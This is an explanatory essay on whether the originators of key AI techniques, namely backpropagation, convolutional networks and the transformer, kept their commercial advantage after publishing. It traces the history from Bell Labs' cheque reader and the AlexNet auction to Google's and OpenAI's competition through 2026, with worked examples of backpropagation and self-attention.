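# Do the originators of foundational AI techniques keep their advantage after publishing?

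## What does it mean for an originator to keep its advantage?

The people who devised most of the techniques behind modern artificial intelligence published them, so anyone could read about the ideas and use them. The best-known case is the transformer, a design for neural networks that underlies today's chatbots. Eight Google researchers developed it over about five months and described it in a 2017 paper, "Attention Is All You Need". Most of the public first encountered it through another company's product, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The T stands for "transformer", and CTV News notes that ChatGPT was OpenAI's first consumer product. By the following summer, The Japan Times (2023) was describing the transformer as an invention that "would come back to haunt" Google. Whether Google lost by publishing, and whether other originators fared the same way, depends on who counts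 as the originator, how one measures an advantage, and what one compares the outcome with.

### What a paper gives away

A technique is a method, such as a way of arranging or training a neural network. A model is a particular program made with such methods. It consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and a large language model has billions of them. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) gives an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year.

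The transformer is a technique, and GPT-4 is a model built with it. A rival could learn the technique from the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need", but it still had to find the text, chips and engineers to train a model.

Many firms can use a published idea at the same time because using it does not use it up. A chip busy with one company's training run is unavailable to another, but OpenAI's use of the transformer did not reduce Google's ability to use it. After publishing, Google could still use the transformer as before, but it no longer had exclusive use of it.

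How much that matters depends on what economists call appropriability and complementary assets. Appropriability is the degree to which an originator can keep the gains from an invention for itself, through patents, secrecy or a head start. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece calls it tight for the formula of Coca-Cola syrup and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for finding the best plan under constraints, which is almost impossible to protect. Complementary assets are whatever else a firm needs to profit from the technique. Teece lists marketing, manufacturing and after-sales support; in AI the list would start with chips, data, customers and a way to reach them.

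### Who counts as the originator

"Originator" can mean a person, a laboratory or a company, and whether the transformer's originator kept its advantage depends on which is meant. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer paper's eight authors, left Google and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his team back, and in June 2026 he left again to join OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Around the same time, the chipmaker Nvidia hired the team of another author, Ashish Vaswani. Publishing the transformer seems to have been very good for the careers of individuals like these.

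*Attention Is All You Need* had eight authors, several of whom worked at Google Brain. Google merged that laboratory with DeepMind, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023, so its separate record ends there. All eight authors had left Google by the time Llion Jones, the last of them, left to start his own venture, as PYMNTS's *End of an Era at Google DeepMind Hints at New Future* reported. Google then paid heavily for the return of one of them and lost him a second time. It also has a very large business that runs on transformers. The authors became sought after, the laboratory can no longer be assessed separately, and people still argue about the result for the company.

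These departures also matter because, as Axios points out, the most coveted researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments, which no paper or code contains. Teece calls such knowledge tacit, meaning that others struggle to acquire it unless someone who has it can show them. A company can therefore keep much of the skill of using a technique after publishing it, but can lose that skill when researchers leave, even if it has kept the technique secret.

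The result also depends on how organizations are counted. Cottier and colleagues count DeepMind separately from the rest of Google because it long operated with considerable independence. That choice is reasonable, but Google's position looks stronger when the two are combined.

### Four yardsticks

People who say that a company is "ahead" in AI usually mean one of four things: it deployed a technique first, it has the most users some years later, it earns the most revenue, or its models do best on tests run by someone other than their maker. Deployment here means putting the technique into a product or service that people outside the laboratory use. By this definition, a transformer working unseen inside a search engine counts as much as a chatbot, so the first company to deploy a technique may not be the first the public notices.

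Measures of advantage often conflict. In spring 2025 The Decoder judged that Google had the most powerful model on the market, Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though its chatbot was well behind ChatGPT in users. A company can also lead on tests with a model that hardly any of its users can access. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that in October 2026 Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon topped one index of AI models, but Google at first offered it only to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Earlier that month, people with free Gemini accounts had lost access to every model except Flash-Lite.

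Different measures of research also rank companies differently. For 2010 to 2023, Cottier and colleagues found that Google and Microsoft had the most publications and citations, while OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind had the most citations per paper. OpenAI had carried out the largest known training run. They also found that developers of the ten largest publicly documented language models had adopted Google's inventions most often by a wide margin, with OpenAI's adopted about a third as often. This is good evidence that Google originated a great deal, but it doesn't show whether Google profited, because adoptions by rivals count towards the total.

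Revenue may be the hardest measure of advantage to apply, although it sounds the firmest. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $63.35 billion from search and related business and $30.71 billion from its cloud division, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its accounts do not separate the revenue that depends on the transformer from what it would have earned without it. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026), Alphabet's chief executive, presented the gains from AI as growth in search and cloud revenue. Rijo notes that the October documents give no revenue for the Gemini app and no number of paying AI subscribers. OpenAI's revenue is easier to interpret because the company sells little besides AI, but most of its users do not pay. Of the more than 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT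 each week in late 2026, a little over 100 million paid, or roughly one in twelve, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

User counts need the most care because companies choose the period over which they count. A monthly figure includes everyone who opened the product at least once that month, and a weekly figure includes everyone who opened it at least once that week. Every weekly user is also a monthly user, so the monthly figure is at least as large, and the gap depends on how often people return.

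One chatbot's lead over another can depend on whether users are counted by the day, week or month. Nerdschalk's *Google Reveals Gemini AI Has 350 Million Monthly Users Amid Court Testimony* reports figures that Google disclosed in an antitrust case. In March 2025, Gemini had 350 million monthly users and 35 million daily users, while Google estimated that ChatGPT had about 600 million and 160 million. ChatGPT therefore had 1.7 times as many monthly users as Gemini and 4.6 times as many daily users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was meanwhile citing at least 500 million weekly users. All three ChatGPT figures could be right, but comparing Altman's weekly figure with Gemini's monthly one would give a ratio of 1.4.

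The same problem arose in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, and a month later Alphabet announced that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users. OpenAI's monthly total must have been at least 1.2 billion, so it was probably still ahead of the Gemini app, but these figures don't show by how much.

Companies may also define "active user" differently, as The Jerusalem Post cautioned about the court figures, and The Decoder noted that Google had an interest in looking small before an antitrust court. The comparison also depends on which products are counted. AI Mode, a feature of Google's search engine, had over a billion monthly users by July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Adding these to the app's users would count many people twice, but leaving them out understates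 Google's size.

Companies also choose the measure that makes them look best. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had six times as many visits and sessions as the next largest AI app, and that people spent four times as long on it. The research firm Comscore counted prompts, the requests that people type, and found a much smaller lead in the United States. Rijo gives ChatGPT 50 per cent and Gemini 30 per cent of prompts across seven assistants in June 2026, compared with 70 and 17 per cent in January. Comscore did not publish its panel sizes or margins of error, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but the shares changed so much in five months that any claim about who leads needs a date.

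### Compared with what?

Even if everyone agreed on the originator, the yardstick and the date, ranking second would not show that the originator was wrong to publish. Its rank compares it with its rivals, but someone deciding whether to publish needs to compare how the originator did with how it would have done if it had not published.

An originator can benefit from publishing even if it loses its lead, and it can stay ahead even if publishing hurts it. For example, a laboratory with a brilliant idea but no money for chips might publish, and a richer firm might then build the product. The laboratory would lose the race but gain a reputation and a stream of good recruits, whereas secrecy would have left it with an idea it could not afford to use. Another company might publish and stay six months ahead of everyone else, when secrecy would have kept it two years ahead. It would still lead,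 but by eighteen months less than if it had kept the idea secret.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the originator had not published, so any answer has to come from indirect evidence. One clue is how soon others would have found the technique on their own. If a rival was a year away from the same idea, publication shortened the originator's exclusive use by at most about a year. Another clue is what the originator did with the technique while it had the chance to move first.

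On this second point, Google's co-founder Brin (2025) acknowledged in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, that the company "didn't take it all that seriously" when it published the transformer paper, and did not necessarily invest in scaling up the compute. He said Google was also "too scared" to release chatbots to the public because they "say dumb things", while OpenAI "ran with it". He added that OpenAI had drawn on former Google people such as Ilya Sutskever, though Sutskever left before the transformer existed, so he brought OpenAI his skill rather than this technique.

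Brin was speaking to a friendly audience about events eight years earlier, and a founder might rather blame timidity than a decision to publish. But he was admitting an error, and admissions are usually more credible than boasts. If he is right, secrecy would have slowed OpenAI down without making Google any quicker, because Google was in no hurry to use the technique. Publishing the paper also did not give away the complementary assets that Brin credits for Google's present position, among them its own AI chips, which go back about twelve years, and data centres on a scale that few others have. So Google's slow start is weak evidence of how much publishing hurt it, because much of the delay had other causes.

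### Why famous cases mislead

Writers collect stories about inventors who lost out because they are memorable. Teece opens with EMI, the British electronics and music company that developed the CAT scanner, a machine that builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. He also cites the firm that introduced the pocket calculator, the maker of the first personal computer, and Xerox, whose mouse and icons became part of Apple's success. Teece states that his subject is innovators who lose and the followers who beat them, so his cases can show how innovators lose but not how often.

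Google's own search engine is a case in which the originators kept their advantage. As students at Stanford, Brin and Larry Page developed PageRank, a way of ranking web pages by the links between them. They tried to license it, but Brin recalled that the internet company Excite was not very interested. They described the method in academic papers and built a company on it that has dominated web search for two decades. Stanford also held a patent on the method, so the case is not a clean test of whether an advantage survives publication. Articles about whether inventors keep the benefits of their inventions rarely mention it, presumably because the outcome is unsurprising.

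A second filter affects which techniques are studied. A technique becomes known as foundational because many organisations adopted it, which generally means its originator did not keep it secret. The list therefore leaves out methods that companies successfully guarded, as well as the thousands of published ideas that nobody used. Even the careful data from Cottier and colleagues has this gap. They took their inventions from a published survey of language models, credited each to the earliest paper that introduced it, and checked for adoption in models that their developers had publicly documented, so a firm that had found the same technique earlier and kept it secret would get no credit.

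## Who gained from backpropagation and convolutional networks?

Almost every modern neural network learns through backpropagation. Several people worked it out independently between 1970 and the mid-1980s, and a leading scientific journal published a clear account of it in 1986. Banks began using the method to read cheques about a decade later. The large profits came only after 2012 and went mostly to companies that had not helped invent it.

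### How backpropagation works

The hard part of training a network is knowing which way to adjust each parameter. Most parameters are weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network affects a unit in the next layer. A weight in an earlier layer affects the output only through the layers after it, so its contribution to an error is harder to work out than that of a weight in the last layer, which affects the output directly.

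In a small example network, two inputs feed one hidden unit, which feeds one output. The inputs are 2 and 1, and their weights are 0.5 and −1. In the forward pass, the hidden unit adds its weighted inputs, 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0, and applies the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that turns 0 into 0.5. The weight from the hidden unit to the output is 3, so the output is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the right answer is 1 and the error is half the square of the difference, the error is 0.125.

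The backward pass finds how much each weight contributed. It relies on the chain rule of calculus: when one quantity affects another through a series of steps, the rates of change at the steps multiply. For the weight of 0.5, start at the error and work back. A small rise in the output increases the error by 0.5 times as much. A small rise in the hidden unit's value increases the output by 3 times as much. The slope of the sigmoid at 0 is 0.25, and a small rise in the weight increases the hidden unit's sum by 2 times as much, because the input is 2. Multiplying these gives

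0.5 × 3 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.75.

The result is positive, so raising the weight would increase the error, and the computer therefore lowers the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.425. Running the network again with only that change gives an output of about 1.39 and reduces the error from 0.125 to about 0.075.

The method is fast because it reuses work. The other weight into the hidden unit needs the same first three factors, so the computer calculates them once and then multiplies by a different input. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), the whole backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights there are. Adjusting one weight at a time and rerunning the network after each change would be hopelessly slow with millions of weights. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research,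 once built a learning machine on roughly that plan. It didn't work, and the experience helped to put him off neural networks, according to Yuxi Liu's essay *backstory of backpropagation*.

### Who invented it?

Backpropagation has at least three plausible inventors, and control engineers had used closely related mathematics to plan trajectories before any of them.

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the efficient general method in his 1970 master's thesis, which included computer code. He wanted to track how rounding errors build up over a long calculation, and he didn't mention neural networks. The thesis was in Finnish, and Liu found almost no citations of it before the 2010s.

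Paul Werbos came to the idea of backpropagation at Harvard around 1971. He had neural networks in mind and, by his own account, was trying to turn Freud's theory of psychic energy into mathematics. His doctoral committee first doubted that the method would work and later told him it was too simple for a Harvard thesis. One of the doubters was Yu-Chi Ho, whom some writers now credit with inventing backpropagation. Werbos got his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to fit a model of nationalism to political data. In his survey, Schmidhuber dates the first application of the efficient method to neural networks to a 1981 work by Werbos.

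The psychologist David Rumelhart, in San Diego, knew nothing of this earlier work when he rediscovered the method in 1982. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of the wider family of methods, lists Parker (1985) among several people who reinvented it. Yann LeCun, then a student in Paris, also published a version in 1985. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the method famous. Its main addition was experiments showing that the hidden units of a network trained this way come to represent useful features of the data without anyone having to specify them in advance. It cited LeCun's paper but neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos. Rumelhart later said that perhaps they should have searched harder for precursors, but that the earlier discoverers hadn't done anything with the idea.

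Who counts as the originator of backpropagation depends on the question. Linnainmaa has the best claim to the algorithm, and Werbos to its use in neural networks. Liu's essay calls Werbos the originator because other researchers took up his work once he managed to publish it. For a question about lost advantage, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams matter most, because most of the field learned the algorithm from their 1986 version.

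None of these people had much of an advantage to lose. Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun all reached the method within about three years of one another, so secrecy would have given any of them only a short period of exclusive use. They also had no product to put it in. Even people who knew the method underrated it. When Rumelhart explained it to Geoffrey Hinton in 1982, Hinton told him why it wouldn't work and continued with a rival approach. A couple of years later, Hinton returned to it and asked his research group for a volunteer to program it. They all refused, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend. Google didn't take the transformer very seriously at first either, as Sergey Brin has admitted.

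### Reading cheques at Bell Labs

The first large commercial use came from AT&T, the American telephone company, whose Bell Laboratories hired LeCun in 1988. He had been working on convolutional networks, a design suited to images. In an ordinary network, every unit has its own weights for every part of the picture, so after learning to spot a vertical stroke on the left, the network must learn to spot it again on the right. A convolutional network slides one small grid of weights across the picture. A grid five pixels square needs 25 weights, however large the picture, and can detect a stroke wherever it appears. Kunihiko Fukushima had described a network with a similar layout in Japan in 1979. LeCun showed that backpropagation could train such networks to read handwritten digits very well.

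AT&T published this work and also patented it. AI Archaeology's *Bell Labs Filed a Patent in 1989 That Described Weight Sharing* says one patent was filed on 30 November 1989 and lists LeCun among its four inventors. Soon afterwards AT&T bought NCR, which made cheque-sorting machines for banks. People then typed in the amount on each cheque by hand. Banks reckoned an automatic reader would pay for itself if it could handle half the cheques with fewer than 1 per cent errors and pass the rest to a human.

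The system that LeCun's group built with AT&T's engineers met that standard. It located the amount on the cheque, cut the writing into possible characters, scored each one with a convolutional network called LeNet, and chose the best-scoring string that made a valid sum of money. LeCun recounted the history in a thread of posts, preserved in flyingpenguin's *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell Labs*. A French bank, Crédit Mutuel de Bretagne, was the first to use the system, to check amounts in its cash machines, and banks began using it more widely in 1995. NCR's machines ran it in several American banks from June 1996.

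LeCun wrote in *Biographical Sketch* that the neural network handled between 10 and 20 per cent of all cheques in the United States in the early 2000s. The figure is his own, and he opens the page with a warning about bragging, but even half that share would mean that one neural network handled a noticeable part of the country's payments years before most people had heard of the technology.

In 1996, just as the product was taking off, AT&T split into three companies. The researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers who had turned the research into a product went to Lucent, the new telephone-equipment company, and the product went to NCR. The lawyers gave NCR the patents too. LeCun complained that nobody at NCR knew what a convolutional network was, while he could now hardly work on his own invention. He switched to image compression and returned to the subject only after leaving AT&T in 2002,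 hoping that NCR wouldn't notice. He celebrated with a bottle of champagne when the patents expired in 2007.

LeCun concludes that patents do harm when they are separated from the people best placed to build on them. flyingpenguin objects that the company selling the product was the sensible owner. That seems right for cheque reading, since NCR had the machines and the customers, but NCR didn't have the people who might have found the next use. It is hard to tell how much harm this did. LeCun adds that neural networks were going out of fashion by then, and the computers of the late 1990s could not have trained the networks that later made the field lucrative.

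### AlexNet

A contest changed researchers' minds. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford had completed in 2009, became the basis of a yearly competition in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. Programs are usually scored by their top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right label is not among the program's five best guesses. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, later called AlexNet, which scored 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The team's own account is *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue.

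Much of AlexNet was old. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it with backpropagation, and its layout came from LeCun's line of work. They added some improvements, including a simpler replacement for the sigmoid that made training several times faster, but the largest change was in scale. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images. The team wrote that researchers in the 1980s had wrongly concluded that deep networks were too difficult to train, when the networks needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

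The originators of backpropagation supplied neither the data nor the computation. The data came from Li's group, and the computation came from graphics chips made by Nvidia, which had released software in 2007 that let programmers use them for general calculation. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history from the Computer History Museum, describes Alex Krizhevsky training the network on two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. Each training run took five or six days. Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland had already trained a convolutional network on graphics chips in 2011. It won four contests, but on smaller sets of pictures, and most vision researchers were unmoved. The Toronto team was the first to try the combination on a problem large enough to persuade people.

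### The auction

Days after the AlexNet paper appeared, the Chinese internet company Baidu offered $12 million to hire Hinton and his two students for a few years. Hinton guessed that companies would pay more for a business than for three employees, so he founded DNNresearch, which had no products and no plans to make any. He auctioned it by email in December 2012 from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe (Metz, 2021, *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*). The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a London start-up. DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Microsoft left for good at about $22 million. Baidu and Google kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton stopped the auction and chose Google, although the price was still rising.

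Hinton chose Google partly for the people he would work with. He had spent several months of that summer there with the engineer Jeff Dean, as what Jacobs (2025) calls a "64-year-old intern" in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*. When the sale became public in March 2013, Hinton wrote that he was betting on Google's team "to be the epicenter of future breakthroughs" (quoted by the news site Vator). The company's computers also attracted him. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that Google had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". Its computers helped Google recruit people who knew how to use them.

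It is less clear what else the $44 million bought, since the paper was public and the team had released its code for running such networks on graphics chips. On 23 May 2013, Google (2013) announced on its search blog that people could now search their own photographs by what was in them. Rosenberg (2013), in *Improving Photo Search*, explained that the software automatically tagged pictures with thousands of concepts, such as "flower" or "jet ski". According to a passage from his post quoted in ArnoldIT's *Image Search and, of Course, Google* (2013), Google's engineers first built models similar to the winning team's, using the company's own software for training large networks, and found that these had double the average precision of other approaches they had tried. Google then acquired the rights. The technique went from university laboratory to launch in a little over six months.

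Six months before 23 May is late November 2012, before the auction, so Google was probably testing its own version of AlexNet before it owned DNNresearch. It could do so because the paper was public. The purchase gave Google legal certainty and three people with rare experience, and it seems to have valued these more than any secret. Google also got AlexNet's original source code. Hsu spent five years negotiating with Google for permission to publish the 2012 version. It came out in March 2025, long after other programmers had rebuilt the network from the paper.

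The losing bidders could still compete. Wang's *Deep Learning for Image Understanding in Bing* described Microsoft's use of such networks in image search in November 2013, so Google was ahead of that losing bidder in that product by six months at most. Facebook, which had not bid, hired LeCun that December to run its new research centre, as the machine-learning blog Marginally Interesting (2014) noted. Google also bought DeepMind a month later. Few people knew how to train these networks, and within about a year of the auction a handful of rich companies had hired many of the best-known experts.

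### Who came out ahead?

AT&T did surprisingly well on the four measures for a while. It deployed convolutional networks on a large scale first, about eighteen years before Google's photo search. An independent test in 1995 found its cheque reader better than other commercial systems, and by LeCun's figure many people depended on it without knowing. Revenue is harder to judge because the reader was one part of the machines that NCR sold. By 2012 neither company was ahead on any of the measures. Publication doesn't seem to have been the reason, since AT&T had also patented its work and reached the market first before it divided the researchers, engineers and patents among three companies.

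The universities behind the 1986 paper had no products, so most of the measures hardly apply to them. Hinton gained far more from the auction than his two co-authors, but he was selling his recent work and his students' skills, and nobody had to pay him to use backpropagation. He also received the Nobel Prize, though he later joked to Hsu that AlexNet had been Sutskever's idea and that Krizhevsky had made it work.

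Google gained most from the second wave, at least at first. It already had the complementary assets (computers, photographs and users) and could afford to hire the researchers. The price looks small now that Google has paid more than forty times as much to bring back Noam Shazeer and part of his team.

AlexNet came 26 years after the 1986 paper, so even a ten-year head start would have run out long before the large profits arrived. The patents on convolutional networks expired five years before the Toronto team's victory. Keeping backpropagation secret would have worked only if nobody else had found it in all that time, and several people found it in the first half of the 1980s alone.

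The delay after 1986 was long because the necessary data and computers did not yet exist. A long delay favours whoever has the missing resources when they become available, and nobody in 1986 could have known that these would include video game chips. Once the data and computers existed, Google took only about six months to turn a published result into a product. The originator of a new technique in 2013 could therefore expect to profit far sooner than Rumelhart could have. Its rivals could too, so even a lead of a few months was worth having.

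## Did Google lose its lead by publishing the transformer?

The people who worked out backpropagation lacked the data and computers to profit from it. Google had both when it published the transformer in June 2017, along with its own AI chips and a search engine that more than a billion people used. But it was OpenAI that made the technique famous, with ChatGPT, nearly five and a half years later. The paper gave OpenAI an early start, but Google probably lost its lead more because it was reluctant to release a chatbot and to spend heavily on training one.

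### How self-attention works

Self-attention, the calculation at the centre of the transformer, adjusts the network's representation of each word according to the words around it. In "steep river bank", for instance, "river" shows that "bank" means the edge of a river and not a place to keep money.

The network first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. It multiplies this vector by three tables of weights to get three new vectors, called the word's query, key and value. Roughly, the query describes what information would help to interpret the word, the key describes what kind of information the word offers to others, and the value is that information. Backpropagation sets the weights during training, so nobody has to specify that "river" helps to interpret "bank".

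Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row for each word, and d is the length of each query and key. The term QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying each number in the query by the corresponding number in the key and adding up the results. The total is high when the query and the key match.

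As an example with invented numbers, let d be 4 and let the query for "bank" be (2, 1, 0, 0). The keys are (0, 0, 1, 1) for "steep", (2, 0, 0, 1) for "river" and (0, 2, 1, 0) for "bank" itself. Comparing the query with each key gives 0, 4 and 2, and dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The weights are 0.09 for "steep", 0.67 for "river" and 0.24 for "bank".

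The new vector for "bank" is a mixture of the three values in those proportions. Suppose one number in each value measured how closely the word relates to water, with 0 for "steep", 1 for "river" and 0.5 for "bank". The mixture would be 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.79, so "bank" would have moved from 0.5 towards "river". In a real network, single numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.

Dividing by √d keeps training stable. Without it, long vectors tend to produce large scores, and softmax gives nearly all the weight to one word. Small changes to the network's parameters then hardly alter the result, so backpropagation gets almost no error signal.

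The standard version of the transformer ran eight self-attention calculations in parallel, each with its own weights, so that different ones could pick up different relationships between words. Self-attention alone ignores word order, so the designers added a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark its position. They also blocked the part of the network that writes text from using later words, since it has to predict them.

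Llion Jones, one of the transformer paper's eight authors, remembered when the model began to work. In "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", "it" means the animal, but if "wide" replaces "tired", "it" means the street. Jones watched the network make this distinction and thought, "This is special", according to a July 2023 Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished.

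### Why it suited parallel chips

Before the transformer, most language systems used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Each step needs the result of the step before, so a 1,000-word text takes 1,000 steps in a row. Graphics chips have thousands of small processors that work at the same time, so running the steps one after another wastes much of their capacity.

Self-attention removes the waiting because the comparison of "bank" with "river" doesn't depend on the comparison of "bank" with "steep". A chip can therefore do all the comparisons at once by multiplying large tables of numbers. Distant words also affect each other directly, whereas a recurrent network has to carry information through every word in between. The time savings apply mainly to training, because a finished transformer still writes its output one word at a time.

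The drawback of self-attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples them. For n words and vectors of length d, a self-attention layer takes roughly n² × d operations, and a recurrent layer takes n × d². With 50-word sentences and vectors of 512 numbers, self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer. Above 512 words it needs more, though the chip can still do them in parallel.

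Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on translation using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how much a machine's translation overlaps with human ones. The larger transformer scored 28.4 on English to German, compared with 26.36 for the best earlier result, which combined several networks. Training it took three and a half days on eight Nvidia graphics chips, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A smaller version trained for twelve hours scored 27.3, still higher than any earlier published model, and used about one twenty-third of the compute of the best earlier result.

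A university laboratory could have afforded to train the 2017 transformer, and Google released the code, so others could copy the result cheaply. Later models cost far more to build, since GPT-4's estimated training compute is nearly 900,000 times the figure for the 2017 model. "Attention Is All You Need" contained almost nothing about how to train on that scale or whether it would be worth the money.

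### In search first, as a chatbot much later

Google knew early that the transformer was useful for more than translation. In *Transformer*, an August post on the company's research blog, Uszkoreit (2017) described it as "particularly well suited for language understanding".

OpenAI adopted the transformer within a year. The original model had two halves, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. OpenAI's GPT-1, released in June 2018, used only the decoder and learned by predicting the next word. Google's BERT followed in October 2018 and used only the encoder. It learned by filling in missing words from the context on both sides, which made it good at interpreting text but poorly suited to writing it.

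In October 2019 Google began using BERT in its search engine to interpret what people typed, so it had a transformer in its most important product three years before ChatGPT. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, notes that such models can also help produce the boxes of facts beside the search results. BERT appeared sixteen months after the transformer paper, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in Bloomberg's column that the technique stayed in "relative hibernation for years" and that Google took a long time to apply it even to BERT.

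The column is right about chatbots. Google described one called Meena in January 2020 and announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but it didn't open either to the general public at the time. It did let selected people try tools built on LaMDA. One tester, the novelist Robin Sloan, found a writing assistant impressive at first and then disappointing in "a million little ways". In an embarrassing episode in 2022, Google fired an engineer who had published a conversation in which LaMDA claimed to be conscious.

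In November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google vice president of research Zoubin Ghahramani told the Associated Press that the company didn't want people to be able to mass-produce text without controls. He thought it would be irresponsible for Google to lead the way.

Google's management declared a "code red", an internal emergency, because it feared for the search business. The company released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, introduced the Gemini family of models that December and renamed the chatbot Gemini two months later. Bard was weaker than ChatGPT, but Google released it less than four months after ChatGPT came out. Google evidently already had most of what it needed, and had waited so long before November 2022 more by choice than because of technical problems.

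### Google's position since ChatGPT

Google caught up, fell behind again and caught up a second time. In The Decoder's judgment, it already had the most powerful model on the market in spring 2025. The fullest account of what followed is Nolan's (2026) Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, which is based partly on interviews with DeepMind staff. Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, and this time it was OpenAI that declared a code red.

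The next large model was supposed to be Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google promised it for June 2026, then missed that date and another in July. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that it never came out. Google released smaller and cheaper models in the meantime. 刘 (2026) reported in *Gemini掉出全球前十，谷歌新模型为何没能赢得掌声？* that by 22 July Google had no model in the top ten of the index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Models from two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Zhipu, ranked above Google's best.

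Nolan's sources blamed decisions made in the summer of 2025. One engineer said Google had focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals worked on coding and agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, and chief scientist Jeff Dean left. That month, the research firm SemiAnalysis said DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory.

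That verdict held for less than two months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google back among the top three laboratories on 30 September. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked that model first. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) described Google's fourth release in seven weeks.

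| Date | Google's best model | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 | Ahead of all rivals, according to Nolan |
| 22 July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Outside the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First, with 59 points |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third, with 61 points |

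The ranks are more reliable than the scores here, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index during this period. Argon scored 53 in September but about 50 on the version introduced in late October. Carbon's first place also meant fairly little in practice, because only selected users could try it at launch, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it within three weeks.

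Neon was a more practical success. Google released it to the public immediately, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that it replaced Argon in the Gemini app. Neon also roughly matched Anthropic's best models at coding, the weakness DeepMind's engineers had complained about in the summer, and it cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5.2.

In late November Google's rank depended on the test. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Google's Carbon, Argon and Neon took the first three places for the week ending 22 November on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. These votes measure which answers people prefer, and those may not be the correct ones. On Arena's separate ranking for agents, Claude Fable 5.2 came first and Neon second, according to 杨's *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (2026).

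It is less clear why Google recovered so quickly. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that DeepMind's new head credited recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. That may be true, but the explanation also makes Google's AI look good. Google had announced in July that it had begun its largest training run so far, for Gemini 4, so part of the recovery was already under way when SemiAnalysis wrote the company off.

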